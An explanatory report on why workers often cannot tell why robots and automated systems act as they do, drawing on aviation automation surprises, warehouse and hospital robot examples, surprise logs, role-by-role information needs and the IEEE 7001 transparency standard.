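# Explainability Gaps for People Who Work Alongside Machine Agents, and How Staff Learn Machine Behaviour by Observation

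## What it means for a machine's reasons to be hidden from the people around it

Robots carry goods through warehouses, patrol hospital wards and scrub airport floors among people who did not build them and mostly do not control them. These people can see what the machine does but often not why, so they have trouble guessing what it will do next. Researchers call such a system opaque, meaning that some barrier keeps a person from understanding it. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) note in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that a system that is opaque to a layperson can be transparent to an expert, so the barrier may lie partly in the person.

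### A robot stops in an aisle

In a warehouse, a mobile robot carrying a rack of parcels stops halfway down an aisle, although nothing is blocking it. A worker is coming the other way with a loaded cart that is slow to start and even slower to stop. She has just enough room to pass, and she can go now, wait, or back out.

The robot is a *machine agent*, meaning a robot, vehicle, control system or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal. "Chooses" means only that nobody commands each step. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, object even to that word because they think machines execute processes and do not decide anything. Similarly, the robot's "reason" for stopping is whatever mix of sensor readings, rules and instructions produced the stop, and does not imply a motive. Its *policy* is the rule, written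 or learned, that determines what it does in each situation.

The woman with the cart is a *co-worker*, someone who shares a workplace with a machine agent but doesn't control it. An *operator* is responsible for running, supervising or correcting the agent, and may be in another building.

A worker pushing a cart towards a stopped robot can't tell from the aisle why it has stopped, but knowing the reason would help her predict what it will do next. If its sensors detected her cart, it will probably stay still until she has passed. If it is waiting for another robot at the next crossing, it may move off in two seconds. If a wheel motor has failed, it will stay there until somebody comes for it. If an operator has paused it, it will restart when that person presses a button.

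So she falls back on her *mental model*, the idea of how the machine behaves that she uses to predict it. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues) says that mental models decay with time and lack of practice, and degrade under fatigue and stress. *Situation awareness* means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. So far she has only noticed the stop. Her *workload*, the mental effort the task demands, is already high if she is steering a heavy cart, watching for forklifts and running late.

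Transparency and explanation can both help staff. *Transparency* means showing the machine's state, reasons and expected next steps while it works, for instance with a lamp that has separate colours for "waiting" and "broken down". An *explanation* is an account of why the machine took a particular action or how it generally decides. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, calls explanations of a single decision local and assigns them mainly to end users, and calls explanations of the overall logic global and assigns them mainly to developers. That division suits an accident inquiry better than daily work in the aisle. A local explanation tells the worker why the robot stopped this time, but she also needs at least a rough version of the general rule because she will meet the robot again tomorrow.

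The *explainability gap* is the difference between what a person needs to know about a machine's reasons and what that person can find out in time to use it. Time is part of the definition because a correct explanation can arrive too late. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, work through an invented air traffic control case in which software recommends a landing order. They count it as a failure if the controller cannot make sense of the recommendation or takes too long to do so. They argue that after enough of these failures, people may stop looking at the output or follow it without understanding it.

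The warehouse case is also invented, but Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) describe a similar real one in *Walking with Robots*. They followed two cleaning robots around a major European airport and collected six hours of video. In one clip, a robot halts directly in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child, and everyone stops for a few seconds. When the pedestrians start to walk round it, the robot sets off again into the new path of the mother and child, who have to hurry to get clear. People near a stopped robot cannot tell whether it is giving way to them or is stuck, which researchers in the field call the halting problem. Brown and colleagues chose clips that showed such troubles clearly, so the study does not measure how often they happen. The passengers were also unfamiliar with the robots and could rely only on the ordinary habits of walking. Staff who meet the same machine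 every shift have a chance to understand it better.

### Wiener's questions

Airline pilots ran into this problem decades before warehouse staff did. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, observed cockpits as automated flight control was coming into commercial aviation, and Barshi and colleagues give the four things he found pilots wanted to know:

- What is it doing now?
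- Why is it doing that?
- How did I get here?
- What will it do next?

Dislike of the equipment does not explain the questions. Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines, found the crews generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, but with mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight.

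A worker in a warehouse aisle who asks "what is it doing now" wants to know whether the robot is waiting or has failed. Pilots who asked "how did I get here" were largely asking about modes, the settings that govern how an autopilot responds, which can change without the pilot noticing. The worker's equivalent is to ask whether her own cart caused the robot to stop. If it did, backing up may release the robot.

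A worker who wants to get past a stopped machine has to know what it will do next. If a light always meant "no movement for ten seconds", she could pass safely without knowing why the machine had stopped. She needs the reason when there is no such light, or when something happens that the light's designer did not foresee, because then she has to work out the machine's next move herself.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, added complaints they heard from pilots to Wiener's list, including "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" A co-worker has even more reason to ask, since she has no controls. They found the potential for surprise greatest when three conditions hold together: the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the machine is doing and will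 do is weak. The robot in the aisle meets all three. They also found that crews mostly discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour and seldom from the displays, so they often had little time to recover. Similarly, the worker with the cart does not learn that the robot wasn't waiting for her until it starts to roll.

Two of the four questions now appear almost word for word in European law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, requires makers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy to ensure, where relevant, that each machine communicates to operators "what it is going to do and why". Operators are defined as people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. Someone who is only in the danger zone is an "exposed person", whom the clause does not mention. The regulation also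 lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself after a stoppage if doing so creates no hazard. A robot can therefore comply while leaving a worker in the danger zone unsure whether it is about to move.

### Four causes of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, attributes opacity to secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine learning. Mann and colleagues identify eight sources, including the loss of knowledge when the last programmers of an old language retire, and argue that the best remedy depends on the source. For someone preparing staff, it is more practical to sort the causes by where the machine's reason is and who could get at it, which gives four causes.

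Sometimes the designers know why a machine behaves as it does but have never told the staff who work beside it. Suppose the makers programmed a robot to halt when anything enters a two-metre zone, and to stay halted until the zone has been clear for five seconds. The worker's cart triggered this rule. An engineer could explain that to her in one sentence, but none has. In aviation, the Lion Air crew whose Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 did not know that it had MCAS, the flight-control function that kept pushing its nose down. Barshi and colleagues point out that a system can be completely predictable to its designer while its user cannot predict it at all. The failure to tell users may be an oversight, but it can also be deliberate. Mann and colleagues list intellectual property and the fear that people will game a system among the motives for concealment, and a warehouse manager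 might well prefer that staff not learn exactly how to make a robot stop.

The machine has information that its display does not show. For example, a robot stops because its vision software cannot determine whether a strip of plastic wrap on the floor is an obstacle. The robot stores the low confidence score in memory, but its only outward signal is an amber lamp that lights for every kind of stop.

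Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tried to give passers-by this sort of information. A person secretly steered a delivery robot in public places and made it appear to get stuck at ambiguous obstacles. At those moments, a pair of lenses on the robot flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look saw the doubtful object coloured in, a short description of the situation and a request for help, and could answer aloud. After nine days at three locations, the researchers concluded that bystanders could help with a robot's uncertainty. In the first days, however, most people walked past without paying much attention, and adding a waving flagpole did not significantly increase it. The lenses were meant to be unobtrusive, so the study doesn't show how well more conspicuous displays would work, but it does show that almost everyone can miss information that is on display.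 Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reprints a pilot's report of a similar problem. The autopilot had dropped out of the mode that tracks the landing beam, and only a small window showed the change while the main display looked as before.

*Somebody else in the organisation knows the reason.* For example, an operator upstairs may have paused a robot because a cleaner is mopping up a spill further along. The operator knows why the robot stopped, but the worker in the aisle may not even know that there is an operator. European Union rules for autonomous mobile machines provide for a supervisor who receives information and alerts remotely and can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The rules cover how information gets from the machine to the supervisor, but leave it to the employer to get that information to the people standing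 beside the machine.

Mann and colleagues describe a related category, epistemic dependence, for people who must rely on what others know, but they have in mind specialists who cannot assess one another's work, and understanding a spill takes no expertise. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a hospital system that informs more people. Its robot patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends an alert to all staff's phones when it finds a fallen patient or has an internal failure. Anyone who asks can get an explanation. A nurse who reads only the alert learns that something has happened but may not learn why the robot responded as it did. An agency porter whose phone is not on the list would not get the alert and would see only a robot standing in a corridor.

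*The policy was learned from data and has no short human-readable reason.* Amazon Robotics's *DeepFleet* (2025) is a set of models trained on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, and meant to help coordinate and plan large fleets. The published tests cover prediction, not decisions about when a particular robot halts. If a planner of this kind held the robot in the aisle because similar traffic in the training data flowed better when a robot in that position waited, the cause of the stop would be spread across a very large number of numerical weights. An engineer could not look it up in a line of code.

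Wood and Rebera distinguish between systems that are opaque in practice and systems that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it given enough skill and time, but it has too many connections for anyone to go through, or its makers retrain it every few weeks, faster than anyone can review it. It is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, can understand it, for instance because the system formed part of its own program from data and no one can say what that part means. They hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Small learned models may be transparent, so the word "learned" in a supplier's brochure does not establish that a system is opaque.

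### Why the cause matters

A remedy that suits one cause can be useless for another. When the designers know the rule, a line in the induction course is enough to explain it until the rule changes. When the machine stops because of a sensor reading, the reason changes from stop to stop, so the machine has to show it, and the course can only teach staff how to read the signal. When an operator knows the reason, a radio call or a sign at the end of the aisle is enough, and costs less than a more capable robot.

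Learned policies are hard to explain in these ways. Some tools produce simplified accounts, such as a statement of what would have had to be different for the machine to act otherwise. Mann and colleagues accept that an approximation may be the best available explanation where a system's internal patterns do not translate into human concepts. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes software that explains a robot's motion in real time, using camera images and the robot's predicted path. These explanations could help someone anticipate the robot's next move, but it is less clear that they give the actual cause of the planner's choice. A fluent but wrong reason may do more harm than saying the reason is unknown, because staff will rely on it.

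Staff can still learn the limits of a learned policy. European Union rules require makers to build machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. An employer can obtain these limits and teach them to staff, for example that the robot never enters a particular bay or always stops at a set distance from a person. Makers must also provide for data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems to be recorded and kept for a year. That data is only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority asks, so it doesn't help a worker in an aisle.

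Within those limits, people often have to watch the machine and infer its habits. The gap is rarely all of one kind. Mann and colleagues stress that several sources can affect a system at once, and the robot in the aisle could easily be such a case: a learned planner is holding it, its lamp does not distinguish a planned hold from a breakdown, and the operator upstairs can see on a screen which one it is. A second lamp colour or a word over the radio would tell the worker that the robot is working and may move at any moment. She would still not know why the planner had stopped it there, and she would have to estimate how long it would stay from what robots in that spot usually do.

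## Finding out which reasons staff are missing

Staff don't ask questions about a machine that does what they expect, so the search for missing reasons starts with the times it did something else. Aviation researchers call these *automation surprises*, which Woods and Sarter define as situations in which something the automatic flight system does, or fails to do, surprises the crew. They often result from *mode confusion*, in which a person loses track of which mode the machine is in, then presses a button that would have been right in another mode or waits for something the current mode will never do.

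*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) attributes every surprise either to a person's mental model being wrong or to wrong information going into a sound model. Teaching staff how the machine works helps in the first case but does little for someone who knew the rule and misread the display.

### Keeping a surprise log

A surprise log is a running list of these events. It puts together methods that aviation researchers have mostly used separately, and every entry goes through the same steps:

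1. Collect the surprise from staff, an incident report or a simulator session.
2. Write down what the person expected and what the machine did.
3. Mark which of Wiener's questions went unanswered.
4. Assign a cause: nobody passed on the designers' rule, the display did not show the reason, somebody else in the organisation knew it, or the policy was learned and has no short reason.
5. Choose a remedy that fits the cause.

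Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a case from the Boeing 737-300 that can be taken through all five. The aircraft has a flight management system, a computer that can fly an entire route and height profile. Pilots type the plan into a keyboard unit with many pages. For quick changes, they use a separate panel of knobs and buttons called the mode control panel. In a mode called VNAV (vertical navigation), the computer works out where to begin the descent and flies it.

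The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They reached the displayed start of the descent with everything engaged, but the aircraft did not descend. By the time the pilots worked out that they had never changed the cruise altitude in the computer, they had passed that point. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and pushed the speed to its limit.

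| Log field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | A pilot's written account |
| Expected | Descent begins at the displayed point |
| Machine did | Stayed level while speed fell from 280 to 190 knots |
| Unanswered questions | Why is it doing that? How did I get here? |
| Answered wrongly | What will it do next? |
| Cause | Old cruise altitude still in the computer; ask whether the crew knew that this blocks the descent |
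| Remedy | If they did not know, teach the rule; if they did, add a check of the cruise altitude before the descent |

The log needs a line for wrong answers because these pilots would not have said they lacked an answer. They thought they knew what the aircraft would do next until it failed to descend. A correct answer when they levelled off would have prevented the episode.

It is unclear from the account whether the pilots had never learned the rule or had learned it and overlooked the old figure. Whoever keeps the log has to ask them, because teaching the rule would not help a crew that already knew it. A better display might help both kinds of crew, but an airline cannot build one itself and would have to press the manufacturer for it.

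Nine of the reports in the same survey described an aircraft that failed to start descending on time. An old cruise altitude can cause this, but so can forgetting to set a lower altitude on the mode control panel, because that setting overrides the computer's plan. An entry reading only "did not descend" would not distinguish these causes, so the log should also record the machine's settings. In a warehouse, twenty entries reading "robot stopped in aisle" could each have a different reason.

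### What surveys and incident reports bring in

The survey behind this case, by Sarter and Woods, went to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. They averaged 944 hours on the type. In Wiener's earlier study of the Boeing 757, about 55 per cent of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods got similar ratings, but they also asked the pilots to describe each surprise in detail, which makes their results useful for training.

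Vertical navigation (VNAV) caused the most trouble, with 38 reports about its logic and calculations alone. In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the computer's target path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. For instance, if a climb is so steep that the speed leaves its permitted range, the system switches to another mode by itself, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

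A further 54 reports concerned the format of entries and had little to do with how the aircraft flies. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use, and an entry formatted for one version failed in another. The computer responded with "Invalid Entry", which did not help pilots find the right format, and more teaching about VNAV would not have helped either. The airline presumably knew which version each aircraft carried, so a label in the cockpit might have helped more than further training.

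These counts help show what needs fixing, but they are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. The researchers also left out any surprise that only one pilot reported. That is reasonable for a study of common problems, but a hospital with six robots should keep a report even if only one person makes it.

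*Automation surprise* surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, and pilots would have to report even fewer formally. An employer who reads only incident reports will therefore miss most of the surprises.

Incident reports give more context. Trippe and Mauro searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of reports from flight crews and others, for automation-related events at US airlines in 2012. Of the 558 reports they retrieved, 234 described a surprise. For each surprise, they coded what came before it, who noticed it and how the crew recovered. Fifty-five per cent of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, when pilots are busiest, and 13 per cent happened in cruise.

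Of the 213 cases with an identifiable trigger, 66 per cent were triggered by something the pilots had done. In about half of those, the crew was trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth it was coping with an equipment problem. A log that begins at the moment of surprise would leave out these earlier events, so an airline might retrain a pilot when changing arrival procedures would have done more good.

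Other people sometimes notice a problem before the operator does. Air traffic controllers spotted 63 per cent of the course deviations before the pilots did. In a warehouse, a forklift driver might see a robot heading down the wrong aisle while its supervisor is looking at another screen, so the log should be open to people who do not run the machine. Somebody also needs to follow up on the entries. Pilots often wrote that they had called maintenance, but rarely what maintenance had found.

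Watching people train can reveal questions they don't write on a form. Sarter sat in on 15 simulator sessions with 10 crews moving to the 737-300. At first the pilots struggled with basics such as data formats. Later, much like the pilots in the survey, they asked how the parts of the system worked together. Six crews paired a pilot who already knew computerised cockpits with one who did not, and the newcomer sometimes kept questions to himself because he felt he was slowing the training down. A trainer who wants to hear those questions should ask people one at a time.

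### What people would ask a robot

Researchers have no open archive of incident reports on this scale for robots that work among people. They can instead show people a robot at work and ask what they would want to know. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, did this with 100 people recruited online. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing household tasks, such as folding clothes or cooking, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, they wrote two questions about the scene and two more general ones, and rated how important it was that a robot could answer them.

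After removing commands and unintelligible entries, the researchers had 1,893 questions, which they sorted into 12 categories. The commonest types were:

- details of what the robot did and how, 21.4 per cent
- what the robot is able to do, 12.6 per cent
- how well the task went, 10.7 per cent
- why the robot did something, 9.8 per cent

One person sorted the questions. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79 per cent of them, so the broad ranking is more reliable than small differences between categories.

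Wiener's "why" is well down this list, and only 29 questions asked what the robot would do next, probably because the participants were sitting watching a clip and didn't have to get past the robot with a loaded cart. The format also affected what people asked. Details of what the robot did made up 36 per cent of the questions about written reports, but only 16 per cent of those about videos, where people could see the details for themselves. A supervisor who reads a robot's report at the end of a shift is more like the participants who read reports, and a co-worker on the floor is more like those who watched videos.

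Frequency was also a poor guide to importance. Questions about possible problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, made up only 6.1 per cent of the total but had the highest average importance rating, 4.01 out of 5. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second lowest. The gap is modest, but it is a reason not to rank log entries by count alone.

People who rated their experience with robots higher asked more about possible problems and how the robot makes decisions, while novices asked more about plain facts. If the same holds at work, a trainer who consults only experienced staff will prepare a course that leaves out what new staff want to know. The study cannot show whether it does, because participants met each robot once and did not work with any of them. The researchers expect that questions may change with repeated contact.

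### Gaps that staff have not noticed

All of these methods depend on someone noticing that something is missing. Sarter and Woods avoided this limitation by running a simulator experiment. They built the types of problem from their survey and training sessions into a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which twenty pilots flew individually. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 and averaged 1,011 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were just finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and the researchers asked questions during quiet stretches.

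Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Just before take-off, they had to explain how they would abandon it at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers automatically, is still pushing them towards take-off power. A pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose. Some pilots might have done better with their hands on the levers, since they only described the action. Two said they would hold the levers back by force, but the researchers doubted that a pilot who did not understand the system would think of this in time.

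The experiment also included the approach mode, which follows radio beams down to the runway. Only six reports in the survey had mentioned trouble getting out of it, but in the simulator, seven of the 20 pilots knew no way to do so, and only three could name all three ways. The two figures measure different things, because the survey collected events and the experiment tested knowledge. A survey of events can miss gaps in knowledge like this one. Few pilots ever have to leave the mode in a hurry, so most of those who don't know how have had no occasion to discover that they don't.

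Some gaps went unnoticed even during the surprise. The observer switched off the glideslope signal, a beam that gives the correct angle of descent, and the indication disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice.

Experience helped less than one might expect, as the two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots could say what happens when the rate of climb is excessive, but none of the newcomers could. All 14 experienced pilots also knew how to program an intermediate descent to avoid traffic. They had evidently learned a good deal by flying the aircraft, but their knowledge was much patchier on matters that seldom came up in ordinary flights.

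The way pilots learn helps explain how someone can fly an aircraft for a thousand hours and still be wrong about it. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to pick up the rest on the job. But pilots tend to settle on a few methods that work. When the keyboard unit becomes too complicated, they switch to the mode control panel, and the flight continues safely. One version of VNAV descent was rarely used in US airspace, and only eight of the 20 pilots in the simulator knew how it controls speed. A wrong belief about such a mode can last for years because pilots rarely act on it. When they do, the displays may not show them why the result differed from what they expected.

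Some of the pilots' knowledge was also inert: they could recite it but did not apply it. Three could describe what the autothrottle does during take-off, but had not used that knowledge when explaining how to stop. They would have passed a written quiz on it. After the flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, found a similar pattern in a larger group. They gave 202 airline pilots written accounts of surprises and asked for the cause; 178 questionnaires were usable. In the easiest case, an aircraft overshoots the radio beam marking the runway's centreline because it turned towards the beam too sharply. For this case, 83 per cent of the pilots gave only correct explanations. The figure was 21 per cent for an aircraft in VNAV that missed its height restrictions. Pilots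 can overshoot a beam in the same way when flying by hand, but they cannot see the VNAV calculation.

The captains averaged more than 10,000 flight hours, but neither years of flying nor hours in automated aircraft predicted which pilots would score well. Fewer than 5 per cent of the pilots said they knew little about automation. Some of the scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft they were flying, so the scores probably overstate the gaps in their daily work. Even so, a trainer could not have identified the pilots who needed help by checking their logbooks or asking how much they knew. Prediction tests, which ask people what the machine will do before it does it, can reveal such gaps before they cause harm.

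To remedy this, Mauro and colleagues propose that pilots learn what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. The same list would work for a warehouse robot, and the person keeping the log could check entries against it.

Mode errors and surprises still occurred in more advanced aircraft. The two researchers who ran the 737-300 studies later collected accounts of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose systems act with more autonomy, and then ran a full-mission simulation. There also seemed to be more occasions on which a pilot could step in too late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable.

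The crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990 illustrates the danger. According to Sarter and Woods, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because it was that close, the selection also switched the aircraft into a descent mode that put the engines at idle and ignored the altitude limits in the flight plan. The pilot probably did not realise how close the aircraft was to the previous target, so he may not have expected the mode to change or watched closely for it. The crew discovered the change only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

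### A function missing from the pilots' information

The gap on the Boeing 737 MAX was more basic. The Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS, a nose-down function that Boeing designed to make the aircraft handle like the previous generation of 737. Barshi and colleagues describe the flight in enough detail to separate this gap from two other failures that contributed to the crash.

The trouble began with false readings from the left-hand angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. As the aircraft left the runway, these readings set off the captain's stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the control column, and then alerts that the left and right instruments disagreed. All this happened before MCAS activated, so even a crew with a full description of MCAS would have had to deal with these warnings.

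The design then made the problem harder to stop. MCAS tilts the horizontal tail surface, which the autopilot can also move. If the autopilot drives the nose down by mistake, pulling back on the column trips a switch that stops the motor. Boeing's design disables this switch while MCAS is active, because MCAS is meant to work when the pilot is pulling back. The pilots could not tell which system was moving the tail. Telling them about MCAS would have explained why pulling back stopped the autopilot but not MCAS, but would not have shown them which system was active.

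The crew did not know the rule for when MCAS operates. Retracting the flaps, which give the wing extra lift at low speed, armed it. After MCAS first pushed the nose down, the captain had the flaps partly extended again. If they had stayed extended, MCAS would not have activated again and the flight could have landed safely. But the flaps were retracted again, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of it. Pilots who knew the rule might have left them extended, but nobody can be sure, because the control column was shaking and alerts were sounding.

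The captain also never told the first officer that he was repeatedly countering MCAS with a thumb switch on the control column. After MCAS had activated 21 times, he handed control to the first officer, who did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

It would have been hard to identify MCAS from a surprise log. A pilot who landed safely after it misfired could have written that the nose kept going down, but might well have blamed a system he had heard of. To find a function that is missing from the training material, someone has to get the maker's list of everything the machine can do without a command and compare it with what staff have learned. Barshi and colleagues recommend a similar comparison during design, between a model of the machine and a model of what its user knows.

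Information alone may not be enough. The crew in the second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, reportedly knew about MCAS and had recently reviewed the procedure for disabling it.

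## Deciding what each role needs to know

A surprise log records the questions that staff could not answer, but some of the answers would not have changed what they did. The worker in the aisle may wonder why the planner held the robot there, yet she would do the same thing whatever the reason. An employer can find out which facts matter by listing the decisions each person makes and what each decision depends on.

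### Working back from decisions

For each role, the employer writes down:

- the decisions the person makes about the machine
- the time available for each decision
- the facts that would change it
- what the person has the authority to do

Identifying the facts a decision depends on takes the most care. A simple test is to imagine a fact turning out one way and then the other. If the person would act the same in both cases, the decision does not depend on that fact. Decision theorists use the same test to work out the value of information, and they assign no value to a fact that cannot change a choice.

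Suppose the worker needs eight seconds to get her cart past the robot. She can go if it has sensed her cart or has a failed motor, but should wait if it is held for another robot or an operator has paused it. She therefore needs only two messages, "will stay still while you pass" and "may move". A lamp with a colour for each message would help her more than a screen listing all four reasons.

The operator has to sort the same reasons differently, by who needs to act. A robot that has sensed a cart or is waiting for traffic needs nothing from the operator, a failed motor needs a technician, and a paused robot needs someone to restart it. One "reason for stop" message is therefore unlikely to suit both people, even if it is accurate.

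The time available determines where the information has to be. If the worker has three seconds, she must be able to see the answer on the robot or already know it from training, while a technician who arrives twenty minutes later can look it up.

People also need the authority to act on what they know. The worker may see at once that the robot has stopped for a strip of plastic wrap, but that helps only if she is allowed to pick it up or knows whom to call. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, advising companies on European AI law, warns that an organisational chart does not prove that anyone oversees a system. It asks for a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. In the warehouse, that means settling who may restart the robot, what sign should prompt them to do so, and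 whom the worker should call if that person doesn't answer.

### The stopped robot, role by role

The times and powers below are for the invented warehouse. A real employer would have to check them against site rules and the supplier's contract.

| Role | Decision | Time | Facts that would change it | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-worker | Pass, wait or back out | Seconds | Whether it has sensed her; where it will go; whether it could move before she is past | Move her cart; press the emergency stop |
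| Operator | Leave it, pause it, move it or send someone | Up to a minute | Planned hold or fault; who is near it | Stop, start or move the robot |
| Maintenance technician | Clean, repair or return to service | Minutes to hours | Which sensor or part triggered the stop; whether it has happened before | Take the robot out of service |
| Shift manager | Keep the aisle open or reroute work | Minutes | How many robots have stopped there; how long they stay; any near misses | Close the aisle; withdraw robots |
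| Incident investigator | What caused the event and what to change | Days to weeks | The full log, including commands and what each person was shown | Secure records; recommend changes |
| Outside inspector | Whether the robots may stay in use | Weeks | The maker's limits; test, training and incident records | Under national law, order changes or stop use |

The co-worker needs to know whether the robot has sensed her. Like the cleaning robots at the airport, it may stop for some reason other than to give way.

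Before restarting the robot, the operator needs to know who is near it, and the worker beside it needs to know whether it is about to move. Each has the information the other needs. The table has no column for this, so whoever fills it in should mark every fact that one person has and another needs, then decide how the second person will get it.

A shift manager needs counts of cart stops, which people working in the aisle would not want. One stop means little, but twelve in an hour at the same place may be a reason to reroute the carts. The investigator instead wants every detail of a single event.

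Each row describes a kind of decision, and one person may make several. On a night shift, the same employee might supervise the robots, manage the floor and walk the aisles. If the employer trains him only as an operator, he will know how to read the screen but may not know how to judge a robot from two metres away.

### What research on roles adds

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) proposes six roles for people around a machine learning system. Creators build it, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people affected by the decisions, data-subjects are those whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have more than one role.

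This scheme works well for a bank loan, where the applicant is affected and somebody else decides. It works less well for a worker who shares an aisle with a robot. She is a decision-subject, because the robot's stop affects her, but she also has to act on it within seconds, as an executor would. An employer who classed her only as a decision-subject might give her a complaints form but not the signal lamp she needs to respond in time.

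Tomsett and colleagues derived their set of roles by analysis, whereas Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed senior and mid-career professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. They wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Many needed access to an engineer or vendor they trusted, and some needed to understand the system well enough to explain it to someone else.

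The interviews suggest two additions to the table. A shift manager who has to brief forty people needs an explanation she can repeat to them, in addition to what she needs for her own decisions. Every role should also have a named person to ask, since a display cannot cover everything. However, the professionals in this study did very different work from warehouse staff, so their mixed interest in explanations is weak evidence about co-workers, who may have less background knowledge and fewer people to call. There is separate evidence on what warehouse workers asked for.

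In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues settled on three kinds of question for operators of unmanned boats: why the vehicle did something, why it had to change its plan, and what it would do if its situation were different. They point out that valid behaviour can still confuse an operator, who may then abort the mission. They drew the questions from an in-depth interview with one expert at the company that makes the control software. That is a reasonable way to begin a table, but the expert already knew how the software worked, and the people who run the boats at sea might well have asked different questions.

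### A standard with levels for each group

A buyer who knows what information each role needs still has to write those requirements into a contract. IEEE, the international engineers' association, has a standard for this called IEEE 7001-2021. The AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* gives its publication date as March 2022 and lists it as free to access. The standard covers physical systems, such as care robots, and software, such as programs that recommend medical diagnoses.

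The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, so a system gets a separate level for each group. A robot could have an excellent event recorder for investigators but provide almost no information to the people walking past it.

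In the working group's draft, the levels for users went roughly like this:

1. Documents describe the general principles of operation and give example scenarios.
2. Interactive training lets users rehearse with the system in virtual situations.
3. On request, the system briefly explains what it has just done.
4. On request, it explains what it would do in a given situation.
5. It explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user and the context.

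A buyer or designer can use the standard to specify the levels that a planned system must reach, and an assessor can use it to work out which levels an existing system has reached. The requirements are meant to be testable. For example, an assessor can check whether a robot has a function that explains its last action.

That makes a contract enforceable, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands the explanation. An assessor can confirm that pressing the button produces a sentence, but someone has to try it with nurses to find out whether they can use it while pushing a bed.

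A higher level is also not always better for a particular role. The worker with the cart cannot stop to ask the robot why it halted, so an on-request explanation would help her little. The rehearsal at level 2 could teach her beforehand what a halted robot usually does next. Continuous explanation may add to her workload, a problem that experiments on displays have examined in detail.

The standard has no separate group for co-workers. They are more than bystanders because they meet the machine daily and can be trained, but many never use it. A warehouse that applies the standard should decide explicitly which group they belong to. If it counts them as bystanders, the supplier could meet the contract without preparing anything for their training.

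### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and three of its articles affect what people at work get to know.

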